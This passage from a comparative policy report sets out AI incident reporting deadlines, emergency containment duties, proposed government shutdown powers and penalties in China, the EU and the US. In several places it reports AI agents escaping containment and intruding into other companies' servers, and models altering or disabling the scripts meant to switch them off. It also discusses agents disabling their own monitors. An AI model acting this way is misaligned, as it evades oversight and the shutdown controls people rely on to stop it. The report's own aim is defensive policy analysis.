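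In New York, the wording could change the deadline by days. Under the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours began when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The governor's announcement in December referred to 72 hours after "determining" that an incident had occurred. If a developer had a reasonable belief on Tuesday but made no determination until Friday, the second wording would move the deadline back three days. The Illinois act closely follows the other two state laws, so its limit is probably within their range, but a developer would need to check the enacted text for the exact figure.

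A reporting deadline that runs from when a company learns of an incident favours companies that do not look for incidents. Running the deadline from the incident itself would remove this advantage, but it would also penalise companies for intrusions that nobody could have spotted in time. A legislature could instead run it from when the company knew or should have known about the incident. Courts would then have to decide how much monitoring to expect from a careful developer, which is hard while industry practice is still changing.

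### Who has 30 minutes

Some accounts describe the Chinese rules as stricter than they are. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* (2025) says every network operator has one hour to report serious incidents and 30 minutes to report the most critical ones. A table in JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, applies the 30-minute deadline to critical infrastructure operators.

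According to the CAC official's explanation in Huanqiu, the 30-minute limit applies to the government department that protects a critical sector, not to companies. It covers the time the department has to pass on an operator's report of an incident in the top two grades. The operator has one hour to make its own report, whatever the incident's grade. Mayer Brown and Bird & Bird read the rule the same way.

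Under the two limits together, the national authorities should hear of a major infrastructure failure within 90 minutes of its discovery. For a major incident at an ordinary company, they should hear within five hours, which includes one hour for the provincial CAC office to pass on the report. According to the official explanation, the provincial office passes on only incidents in the top two grades, a condition missing from the English text by CBL Translations.

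Cyber Daily's *Chinese internet authorities call for reporting of major security incidents* (2023) described the 2023 draft, which proposed a first report within an hour of detection and an analysis within 24 hours. The idea that everyone has one hour to report probably comes from this draft. The draft also required a closing report within five working days after the response ended, which the final version extended to 30 days.

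### What a report must contain

China requires the most detailed first report. Article 7 of the Measures lists eight items:

- the organisation's name and basic facts about the affected system;
- the time, place, type and grade of the incident, the harm so far, and the measures taken and their effect;
- the likely development and further harm;
- a preliminary analysis of the cause;
- leads for tracing the source, such as possible attackers, their route and the flaws they used;
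- planned measures and requests for help;
- the state of the incident scene;
- anything else the authorities should know.

Translations of the seventh item differ. CBL Translations renders it as "environmental protection at the incident site" and Mayer Brown as "existing cybersecurity measures", while CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) refers to preserving the scene. The last version makes the most sense, since investigators need the logs and affected machines in their original state. For an AI incident, the evidence to preserve would presumably include the version of the model running at the time.

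After a ransomware attack, the operator must also report how much the attackers demanded and how and when they wanted to be paid. LexBlog points out that this leaves unclear whether the CAC considers paying a ransom legal. A company that discloses a payment may therefore be giving the authorities evidence against itself.

If an operator cannot establish the cause, impact or likely development in time, it may send only the first two items and supply the rest later. Sources differ on the deadline for the rest. CBL Translations gives 24 hours and JETRO gives 72, while Mayer Brown, Bird & Bird and DLA Piper say only that the operator must send the details promptly. The 24-hour limit may be left over from the draft. The 72-hour limit also appears in a note in JETRO's copy of the CAC's reporting form, so it could be an administrative instruction rather than part of the Measures. A company that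 completes its report within 24 hours would be safe under any of these readings.

The form requires less than the full list. According to JETRO's copy, the mandatory fields cover the company and its contact person, the place, type and provisional grade of the incident, the affected facilities, a short account of events, and the harm. The fields for the cause and the likely development are optional. The form lists nine types of incident, such as cyberattack, data security and equipment failure. It has no box for harmful content, although the national standard it is based on includes that category. A company would have to report an agent that exceeded its instructions under "abnormal" or "other".

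The operator must report important new facts as they emerge. It must also send a summary report through the same channel within 30 days after it finishes handling the incident. The summary covers the causes, the response, the harm, who was responsible, what the operator has corrected and what it has learned.

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider may also meet the deadline with an incomplete first report and complete it later. The article sets no deadline for the completed report. After reporting the incident, the provider has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is important for AI because developers naturally respond to a faulty model by retraining or replacing it, which can make the failure impossible to reproduce.

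The Code of Practice is more specific. A signatory's first report to the AI Office gives the incident's dates, the resulting harm and who was harmed, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also describes the signatory's response and any action the signatory recommends to the authorities. The signatory must update this report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed, and describes patterns connected to the incident, such as those in data on near misses.

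California requires much less. SB 53's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The law does not require a root cause analysis or a closing report. A developer with 15 days to investigate could send the state a few sentences and never explain why its model failed, unless the state asks.

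### A theft of weights and user records

Suppose an AI company headquartered in San Francisco discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The intruder has also taken the records of 1.2 million users each in China, the EU and California, including email addresses with unencrypted passwords. The company serves its Chinese users from Shanghai and has its main European office in Dublin. Its model is large enough to fall under both SB 53 and Article 55, it has signed the Code of Practice, and China has not designated it as a critical infrastructure operator. Nobody has been hurt, and the company finishes its response on day 40.

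| Time after discovery | Report or notice | Due? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | First report to the Shanghai CAC office | Yes, because more than 1 million people's data leaked |
| 24 hours | Report to the police in China | Yes, because the intrusion is a suspected crime |
| 24 hours | Urgent disclosure under SB 53 | No, because the theft is not yet a critical safety incident |
| 48 hours | Report of the security flaw to China's industry ministry | Only if the company supplied the flawed network product |
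| 72 hours | Notice to the Irish data protection authority under the GDPR | Yes |
| Day 5 | First report to the AI Office | Yes, for the weights |
| Day 15 | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services | No, because the theft has caused no death or injury |
| Day 30 | Notices to the Californian users | Yes |
| Day 33 | Update to the AI Office | Yes, because the response is still under way |
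| Day 45 | Copy of the user notice to California's attorney general | Yes, if the users heard on day 30 |
| Day 70 | Summary report to the Shanghai CAC office | Yes |
| Day 100 | Final report to the AI Office | Yes |

The first deadline is the hardest to meet. If the company discovers the theft at 9 a.m. on Monday in Shanghai, it is 5 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco, and the report is due by 9 p.m. San Francisco time. 李 and colleagues warn that many multinationals first report to headquarters and wait for approval. The Chinese office may already be late while headquarters is still deciding whether the GDPR applies. 李 and colleagues recommend authorising local staff to start the procedure themselves.

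At hour four, the company may know that the intruder copied the user database but not how many people it covers. It can send the first two items of the Chinese report, but these include the grade, so it needs at least an estimate of that number. A rough estimate is enough in this case, because even if the company counted all 3.6 million users, the leak would remain in the lowest reportable grade and the Shanghai office would not have to alert the national CAC within an hour.

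The stolen weights are probably worth far more than the user records, but China's annex does not clearly cover them. The company still has its own copy, so it is unclear whether the theft caused a "direct economic loss" of 5 million yuan. If the intruder had taken only the weights, the company could have argued that no report was due, unless the authorities regarded them as important data. Because the intruder also took the user records, the company will probably include the weights in its report as part of the harm.

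In Europe, the same event leads to separate notices about the records and the weights. The GDPR notice describes the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. The company may supply these details in phases. The GDPR exempts breaches unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but that exemption clearly doesn't cover stolen passwords. Because the risk here is high, the company must also inform the users without undue delay. Under the Commission's 2025 proposal for a wider Digital Omnibus, the company would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority.

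The company then has to decide whether to tell its Chinese users about the theft. Chinese privacy law requires it to notify the people affected unless it has taken measures that effectively prevent harm. 李 and colleagues call this one of the hardest decisions after a breach, because a notice can cause public anger and silence can bring heavier penalties if the risk turns out to remain. The company will also face accusations of a double standard if European users hear of the theft and Chinese users don't. A simultaneous notice to all users would avoid this and reach the Californians well before day 30.

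California's emergency office may never receive a report of the theft, even though the company is headquartered in the state and the stolen model is one of its most dangerous assets. If someone uses the model four months later and this injures a person, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. The company then has 15 days from discovering this to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to someone's life. New York and Illinois have essentially the same definition, so their similar or shorter deadlines would not start any earlier for a theft in 2027. The White House demand for immediate disclosure does not bind the company either.

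Neither the Chinese Measures nor the Code explains when the theft of a model is over, so it is unclear when the final reports are due. The company can close the hole in its network and reset the passwords, but it cannot recall the stolen model. If it treats containment as the end, as in this example, it will file the final reports before anyone knows what the thief did with the weights, but if it waits until it is certain, it may never have to file them. The authorities could avoid this by setting a fixed date for an interim analysis of the cause.

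### Whether faster reports are better

PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) ranks China's requirements among the strictest in the world. An ordinary Chinese company has four hours to report an incident, while a Californian developer normally has 15 days. The comparison is a little unfair because the Measures mostly deal with outages and leaks that are immediately visible, while a Californian developer may have to work out whether its model deceived it.

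Fast reporting is most useful while others can still prevent harm. If an AI agent is moving through other companies' servers, a warning on the first day lets those companies disconnect the affected systems, but a warning on day 15 mainly helps them understand the damage. Early warning also matters when passwords are stolen, because thieves can try them on other services within hours. Early reports can also show that several companies have suffered the same attack, which none of them could see alone.

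But a fast report also gives the state early control over the information. China's list of report contents includes unrepaired flaws and the route an attacker took, and a government could use these details for its own intrusions as well as for defence. Officials who hear of a failure before the public does can also influence what the company says about it.

A report can also expose the company to a much wider inquiry. DLA Piper warns that the authorities may then ask whether it has met China's security protection requirements, obtained users' consent and followed the rules on sending data abroad. Huld cites the fashion company Dior as a recent example of this. DLA Piper therefore advises a careful internal assessment before filing, despite the short deadline. This is sound advice for a client, but it uses up time the deadline was meant to save, and it gives companies a reason to classify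 a borderline incident as minor.

Very short deadlines can also produce reports that are sparse or wrong. If a regulator passes on a company's mistaken first explanation, other companies may look for the wrong problem. The people who understand the incident best are also the people trying to stop it, so each hour they spend on a form delays the repair. Larger companies can employ a separate team to handle reporting. Bird & Bird recommends round-the-clock monitoring and designated staff with authority to report, which a small start-up may struggle to afford. LexBlog adds that the security tools multinationals use elsewhere may not be available in mainland China.

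Staged reporting deals with much of this problem because the first notice contains only what the company knows, and the analysis comes later. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has the clearest version, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. China's Measures also stage their reports but require the incident's type and grade in the first hours, when these are the details most likely to change. It would be better if the Measures let operators mark the grade as unknown and stated explicitly that an honest correction is not a false report.

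California could keep its 15-day deadline and add a short early notice for dangers that are still developing, such as stolen weights or an agent the developer has not yet stopped. SB 53 already requires notice within 24 hours when lives are at immediate risk, but only once the event has met the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. An early notice would need a lower threshold, because a developer cannot know on the first day what a theft will lead to. The notice could consist of a contact person, the type of system and what others should watch for.

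Staged reporting is a weaker answer to the objection about state control, because authorities can learn where to investigate from even a two-line notice and then demand the rest. A government that wants early and candid reports therefore has to limit what its officials may do with them, even if it shortens the deadline.

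## What companies and governments must do in an emergency

The company that runs an AI system usually has to stop an incident, because it controls the servers and knows how the system works. A government has to step in when the company cannot or will not do so. China and the EU require companies to contain incidents and also give officials the power to intervene, though they wrote most of these rules before AI agents could break into other companies' systems. The United States relies mostly on voluntary advice to companies, and since July 2026 its politicians have been arguing over whether officials should be able to order a shutdown.

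### What Chinese companies have to do

One article of China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to have an emergency plan, start it as soon as an incident occurs, take remedial measures and report the incident. The law does not describe what the plan should contain for a chatbot or an image generator, but TC260's voluntary guide does. The committee's secretariat issued the guide on 15 September 2025, according to China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025). AI Safety in China summarises its four phases.

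In the preparation phase, a provider sets up an incident response team and decides how to respond and when to escalate a problem to more senior staff. It trains the team, runs drills and keeps a regularly updated test library. For a generative model, this would typically hold prompts known to produce harmful or illegal output. The provider can run them before launch, and again after an incident to check that the repair worked.

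The monitoring and warning phase involves watching the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the system's traffic in real time, with automated alerts. Strange inputs may be an attempt to manipulate the model, while an unexplained change in its parameters suggests tampering. A sudden surge in traffic may be an attempt to knock the service offline.

Once an alert is confirmed, the provider classifies the incident, activates its plan, contains the damage and reports to the regulator. Containment includes suspending the service and retraining the model. A company can suspend a service within minutes, but retraining may take days or weeks, so a provider that relies on retraining alone leaves users exposed in the meantime. The interim measures on generative AI already require similar steps for unlawful content.

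In the review phase, the provider audits what happened, shares the lessons and updates its strategy, manuals and training. This phase is the easiest to neglect because the service is running again and complaints have stopped.

The guide closely follows China's existing cybersecurity standards, so companies can give the work to their current security teams. However, the procedure suits familiar failures best. A team trained on it would know how to take a chatbot offline after a data leak, but would find no instructions for an agent that has copied itself to someone else's servers.

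The binding rules on human-like AI services cover emergencies affecting a single user. Providers must intervene after an explicit threat of suicide. They must also be able to recognise risky emotions and dependency, and hand urgent cases to human staff. Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, adds that they need a programme for responding to cybersecurity incidents, a special mode for minors and dedicated support for older users.

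These duties require trained people on call at all hours, which a small companion app may not be able to afford. According to Li, some major platforms suspended their role-play characters while they reviewed the new requirements. Suspension avoids the legal risk, but a lonely user who loses a virtual companion overnight may be worse off. Providers should therefore plan the withdrawal of such a service as carefully as their emergency response.

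### The Chinese state's emergency plans

In February 2025, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that names AI safety among the risks authorities must prepare for. The plan also covers natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to the official summary of his speech, Xi Jinping called for systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. AI Safety in China ranks this among the most specific references to AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document until then. TC260's guide followed five months later.

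TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026 repeats Xi's three elements almost word for word and adds laws and regulations. It also calls for rapid response, timely measures against risks to human survival and development, and research towards shared principles on catastrophic AI risks. These are aims, and the framework's general principles do not specify which official would act or at what point.

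*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk* describes how China is extending its standard emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. It finds that concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning are still under development. The paper suggests borrowing from the safety policies of frontier AI companies, which test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and set in advance which safeguards apply at each level of danger. This would give Chinese planners a measurable warning sign before any harm occurs, which they currently lack. For example, a test result can show that a model can help with a cyberattack months before anyone uses it for one.

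For now, an AI emergency in China would probably fall under the arrangements for network incidents, which are much more developed. The CAC's emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents, published in 2017, sets four colour-coded warning levels and requires provinces and ministries to hold a drill at least once a year. For the most severe incidents, the authorities set up a central command. Under the Cybersecurity Law, officials can demand that operators remove a hazard. With the State Council's approval, they can also temporarily restrict network communications in an area to deal with a major threat to public security.

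The Chinese state has broad powers over networks and a close relationship with the companies that run them, so it does not need a special law to switch off an AI service. It would have trouble recognising an AI emergency that does not look like a network failure, such as an agent doing damage through valid accounts while every system appears to run normally.

### Correction and withdrawal in the EU

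The EU's AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system mainly responsible for fixing it. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct it, withdraw it from the market, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the companies that use the system. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities. Article 26 requires companies that use the system to suspend their use if they see such a risk.

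Article 14 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that a human supervisor can interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping can do more harm than continuing, for example if a surgical robot freezes in the middle of a cut or a traffic system shuts down at rush hour.

After a serious incident, Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not carry out an investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes. This ban is fairly narrow. On a plain reading, the provider may cut off access to a faulty system immediately, because this leaves the system intact, and it does not have to wait for permission once it has notified the authorities.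 The safest procedure is to disconnect the system, save a copy of the model and its logs, notify the authority and then begin repairs.

The market surveillance authority that receives the report has seven days to take appropriate measures. Article 79 sets out a fuller procedure for AI systems that present a risk. The authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach of the Act, orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system on its national market and must inform the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

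This timetable suits a biased recruitment tool better than an agent attacking a power company. EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority decides, but the authority can skip this step when the matter is too urgent to wait, so it could act within hours if necessary. Most of the requirements a system could breach will apply only from December 2027, so the procedure has limited practical value until then.

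For general-purpose models, the Commission holds the powers and exercises them through the AI Office. It can demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model through an interface or by inspecting the source code. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores a requested measure risks a fine.

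The Commission has had these powers since August 2026 but does not appear to have used Article 93 to take a model off the market. Withdrawal would work well against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer could block European customers, but it would do little about a model whose weights are public. TC260's framework lists the same weakness among the risks of open-source models, because nobody can update or repair all the copies at once.

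A European regulator has used privacy law to stop an AI service before. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing among other reasons a leak of conversations and payment details ten days earlier. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The case shows that a regulator can act against a large AI service within days of an incident and lift the restriction once the company responds, although here the company cooperated and the problem was not physically dangerous.

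### The US federal practices

American law requires less of companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and a developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. A promise in the framework to shut down a dangerous model can therefore become enforceable, but the company chooses what to promise. The law does not let the state's emergency office order a shutdown.

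The most detailed advice is in the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, much of which covers preparation before an incident. It advises companies to give an agent access only to the tools and data its task requires, to run it in single-use computing environments, and to route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, preferably to a short list of approved addresses. It also tells developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any misconfiguration, an assumption that the escapes of 2026 support.

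Under the guidance, companies should also build mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. They should have a written policy that sets out the response to each defined scenario, and software that enforces it automatically, because an agent can take thousands of actions before an engineer has read the first alert. Companies should also score the severity of incidents by set criteria, hold drills and give outsiders a way to report what an agent has done to them.

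The ten practices that gHale (2026) lists in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* continue through detection, response, recovery and reporting. During detection, companies should check and protect the monitoring systems as well as the agents. Otherwise, a capable agent could switch off the monitor, or a faulty monitor could report for weeks that nothing was wrong.

In the response stage, companies collect and analyse evidence and shut down the undesired activity. These goals can conflict, because shutting down a program may erase the working memory that would explain its behaviour, while leaving it running to study it prolongs the danger. A company can avoid most of this conflict by storing its logs somewhere the agent cannot reach. Hoefer reports that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report.

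Before an agent resumes work, the company should verify and strengthen the agent's containment. This may be the most valuable practice, since a developer racing its competitors will want to restart an interrupted test the same day, and if the cause of the escape is still unknown, the agent may escape again by the same route. The EU's rules have a similar effect by law for high-risk systems, but the American guidance covers models still in development, where many of the known escapes happened. The company should then report the incident to the affected parties and the public as well as the government.

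### Proposals for an emergency shutdown

A government "kill switch", a legal power to order an AI system offline, gained support in Congress after OpenAI's models intruded into Hugging Face in July 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

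The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the government could also restrict a risky model. Restriction is often the better choice. If an agent is misusing its internet access, cutting that access may be enough, and customers who only use the model to edit text could keep using it.

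The bill had not passed by early December. In November Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to approve shutdown powers in the weeks before its new members take their seats (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). By 8 December he was preparing a broader AI safety bill and wanted federal AI rules to work like HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law (Saxena, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, 2026). HIPAA sets a national minimum and generally lets states go further, so a similar AI law could leave room for a Californian shutdown power.

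California's proposal began with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. The order cites AI agents that defeated security protocols and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. It asked experts to consider a shutoff mechanism but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

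The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, require developers to have verified protocols for containing risks, and expand incident reporting, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

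Saxena (2026) reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the proposed power would apply only when an AI system poses an imminent danger and its developer is unable or unwilling to contain it. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the power more loosely, as one over systems that state officials "deem dangerous". Under the first description, the state could not use the power against a company that has already disconnected its model, while the looser wording would leave the decision to an official's opinion of the model.

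On 23 November Newsom asked the legislature to pass the proposals within 30 days, before he left office. Lawmakers introduced a package on 7 December. It includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Requiring companies to have a shutdown plan is different from letting the state order a shutdown, so it is worth checking whether the text of the bills does both.

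The timetable is also tight. In a regular session, California's constitution bars the legislature from acting on a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three quarters of a house vote to waive the rule. That day is 7 January 2027, three days after Newsom's term ends. Without a waiver or a special session, the next governor will make the decision.

### How ready the plans are

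An emergency plan is useful only if it settles when to act and who may give the order, and if those people have practised it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticises the American proposals for leaving unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified. The table compares all three jurisdictions on similar points.

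| Plan or power | Trigger | Who can act | Practice so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 guide (voluntary) | Four severity levels | The provider's response team | Recommends drills; no public record of one |
| China's national emergency planning | Grades for network incidents; no public threshold specific to AI | Party and government authorities, with a central command for the gravest network incidents | Yearly cybersecurity drills; no AI drill apparent |
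| AI Act, Article 79 | Risk to health, safety or rights, and a breach of the Act | National market surveillance authority | Established for ordinary products, new for AI |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission | No withdrawal of a model apparent |
| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Severity criteria that each company sets | The company | Recommends drills |
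| California's proposal | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | State officials | None, because it is not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies | Department of Homeland Security | None, because it is not law |

The EU has the clearest legal powers, because its law names who can issue an order and on what grounds. China is probably best prepared to carry out an order quickly, since its officials regularly practise for network emergencies and are used to directing companies. Neither has publicly shown that it could handle an AI agent that is still active and resists attempts to stop it.

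CISA held two exercises on AI incidents in 2024. The first, in June, brought together more than 50 experts from agencies and companies at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. SecurityWeek reported that they examined how to share information about incidents in AI-enabled systems and compared their response procedures. The scenario concerned threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of the systems and information connected with it. This was better practice for an attack on a hospital's diagnostic software, for example, than for an attack carried out by an AI model. Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco in September. CISA drew on both for its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025, but the technology has changed a great deal since then.

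Many of the same questions were still open in 2026. The report on NIST's May workshop covers gaps in preparedness and response, and lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. Unclear responsibility could delay an emergency response by hours. A developer can disable a model for every customer, a cloud provider can cut power to the servers, and a business user can revoke an AI agent's passwords. Each may wait for another to act, or act without telling the others and destroy evidence they need.

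A company may also be technically unable to carry out a legal order to shut down a model. TC260's framework cites reports of models that altered or disabled the script meant to switch them off. A company should therefore put the stop mechanism where the model has no access, for example in the controls for power, network connections and passwords. If an agent has already copied itself to other machines, switching off the original does not end the incident, and the authorities would need help from the owners of those machines, which may be in another country.

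To test these points together, officials could give a developer a fictional order on a Sunday night and measure how long it takes to reach someone with authority, stop the model and confirm that no copies are running. The developer would also have to show what would happen to the hospitals and emergency services that depend on the model. The exercise would not require a live shutdown and could show within a day whether the plan works.

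### The fear of abuse

The main worry about a shutdown power is that officials could use it, or threaten to, for purposes unrelated to safety. A governor might dislike a chatbot's answers about an election, or an administration might want to punish a developer that refuses a military contract. The evidence for an "imminent danger" would often be technical and secret, so the public or a court would find it hard to dispute in time. China's 2009 internet shutdown in Xinjiang gives this worry some support. After riots there, the authorities cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months.

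A shutdown ordered by honest mistake could also do harm. Companies and public services now build on a handful of models, so a sudden shutdown could interrupt medical work or customer payments unrelated to the original problem. An official who fears blame for a disaster may order a shutdown too readily, because the harm from an unnecessary one is spread over many people and is harder to see.

Supporters can reply that governments already hold such powers over other dangerous products. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order after two crashes. It did not need Boeing's consent, and airlines kept flying other aircraft. Supporters can also argue that a government without a specific law would improvise in an emergency, using general emergency powers that are usually broader and have fewer safeguards than a statute written for the purpose.

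The reply is convincing if the statute is narrow. It should require evidence of likely physical harm or of an attack in progress, name one official who signs the order, and make the order expire after a few days unless a court extends it. It should also require the mildest measure that would work. Lieu's distinction between throttling, suspending and shutting down a system makes this possible. These safeguards depend on independent courts, so they would offer much less protection in China than in California or the EU.

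A shutdown power could also discourage companies from reporting. A developer that has lost track of an agent might wait another day before telling the authorities if it expects them to switch off its main product. California's two-part trigger reduces this problem because the state has no ground to order a shutdown if the developer reports early and contains the incident. For this to work, the state has to decide beforehand who, other than the developer, will confirm the containment.

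## Confidentiality, penalties and what is learned from reports

A company considers several possible consequences before it reports an incident. The regulator may order a shutdown or fine the company for the failure behind the incident, journalists may obtain the report, and injured people may use it in court. Not reporting is also risky, but how risky depends on the fine for failing to report and the chance that anyone notices.

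### Fines for late, false or missing reports

China's Measures set no fines of their own. As Mayer Brown explains, they leave penalties to the statutes that contain the main reporting duties. One of these is the Cybersecurity Law. Before it was amended, an ordinary network operator that neglected its emergency duties, including the duty to report, could be fined at most 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars). The maximum is now 10 million yuan, but it applies only to the gravest consequences.

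| Law and breach | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|
| **China** | |
| Cybersecurity Law, basic breach | 50,000 yuan |
| Refusal to correct the breach, or harm to network security | 500,000 yuan for an ordinary operator |
| Serious consequences, such as a mass data leak | 2 million yuan |
| Gravest consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 10 million yuan |
| Personal Information Protection Law, serious breach | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
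| **European Union** | |
| AI Act, provider of a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, deployer of a high-risk system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, provider of a high-risk system that fails to report | Apparently left to each member state |
| AI Act, misleading answer to a national authority's request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
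| **United States** | |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Failing to report rarely causes a data leak by itself, so the Chinese authorities would probably impose upper-tier penalties for the operator's poor security and treat the missing report as an aggravating factor. They can also fine the responsible managers and staff, up to 1 million yuan each in the most serious cases. This gives compliance officers in China a personal reason to insist on reporting, which those in California lack because SB 53 penalises only companies.

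For the largest developers, the AI Act has the highest fines, because its fines rise with turnover. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could pay up to $600 million for failing to report under Article 55. For high-risk systems, Article 99 lists the duties whose breach can bring a fine of 3 per cent of turnover. The list oddly omits the provider's duty to report under Article 73, though it includes the deployer's duty to inform the provider and the authorities. On a plain reading, each member state decides what a provider pays for a missing report. A provider without a reporting procedure could still face the 3 per cent fine, because the Act requires such a procedure as part of quality management.

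The same $20 billion company would take about half an hour to earn the amount of California's maximum fine. SB 53 also penalizes only large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the reporting duty as one for large developers. This is wrong under the law's text but close to its practical effect. New York's legislature originally approved maximums of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final figures. Illinois's act follows the same model, so its maximum is probably similar.

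A fine for failing to report an incident deters a company only if the authorities are likely to discover the omission. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and suspicion. If a developer in California hides a failure inside its laboratory, the attorney general would learn of it mainly through the developer's employees. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and inspect a model, and the yearly audit in Illinois might uncover an incident that a developer did not report.

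### Leniency for companies that report

Under the Chinese Measures, an operator may receive a reduced penalty or none if it took reasonable protective measures, followed its emergency plan, effectively limited the harm and reported on time. If it reports late, omits or falsifies information, or conceals the incident, and serious harm follows, the operator and the responsible staff face heavier penalties.

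The offer of leniency is limited. The operator has to meet all of the conditions, and even then the authorities "may" be lenient. One condition depends partly on luck, since a careful company can follow its plan and still fail to limit the damage. A company that leaked its users' records because it ignored a known flaw probably wouldn't qualify however quickly it reported, so the offer does least to encourage reports from companies with serious failings to hide. The leniency also applies only to official penalties, so users could presumably still sue.

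The nearest EU equivalent is in the rules for calculating fines. Article 99 requires national authorities to consider whether the company itself notified the infringement, how far it cooperated, and what it did to limit the harm. Reporting an infringement early can therefore lower the fine, but the Act doesn't promise an exemption. The corresponding rule for general-purpose models requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice, but it doesn't mention self-reporting.

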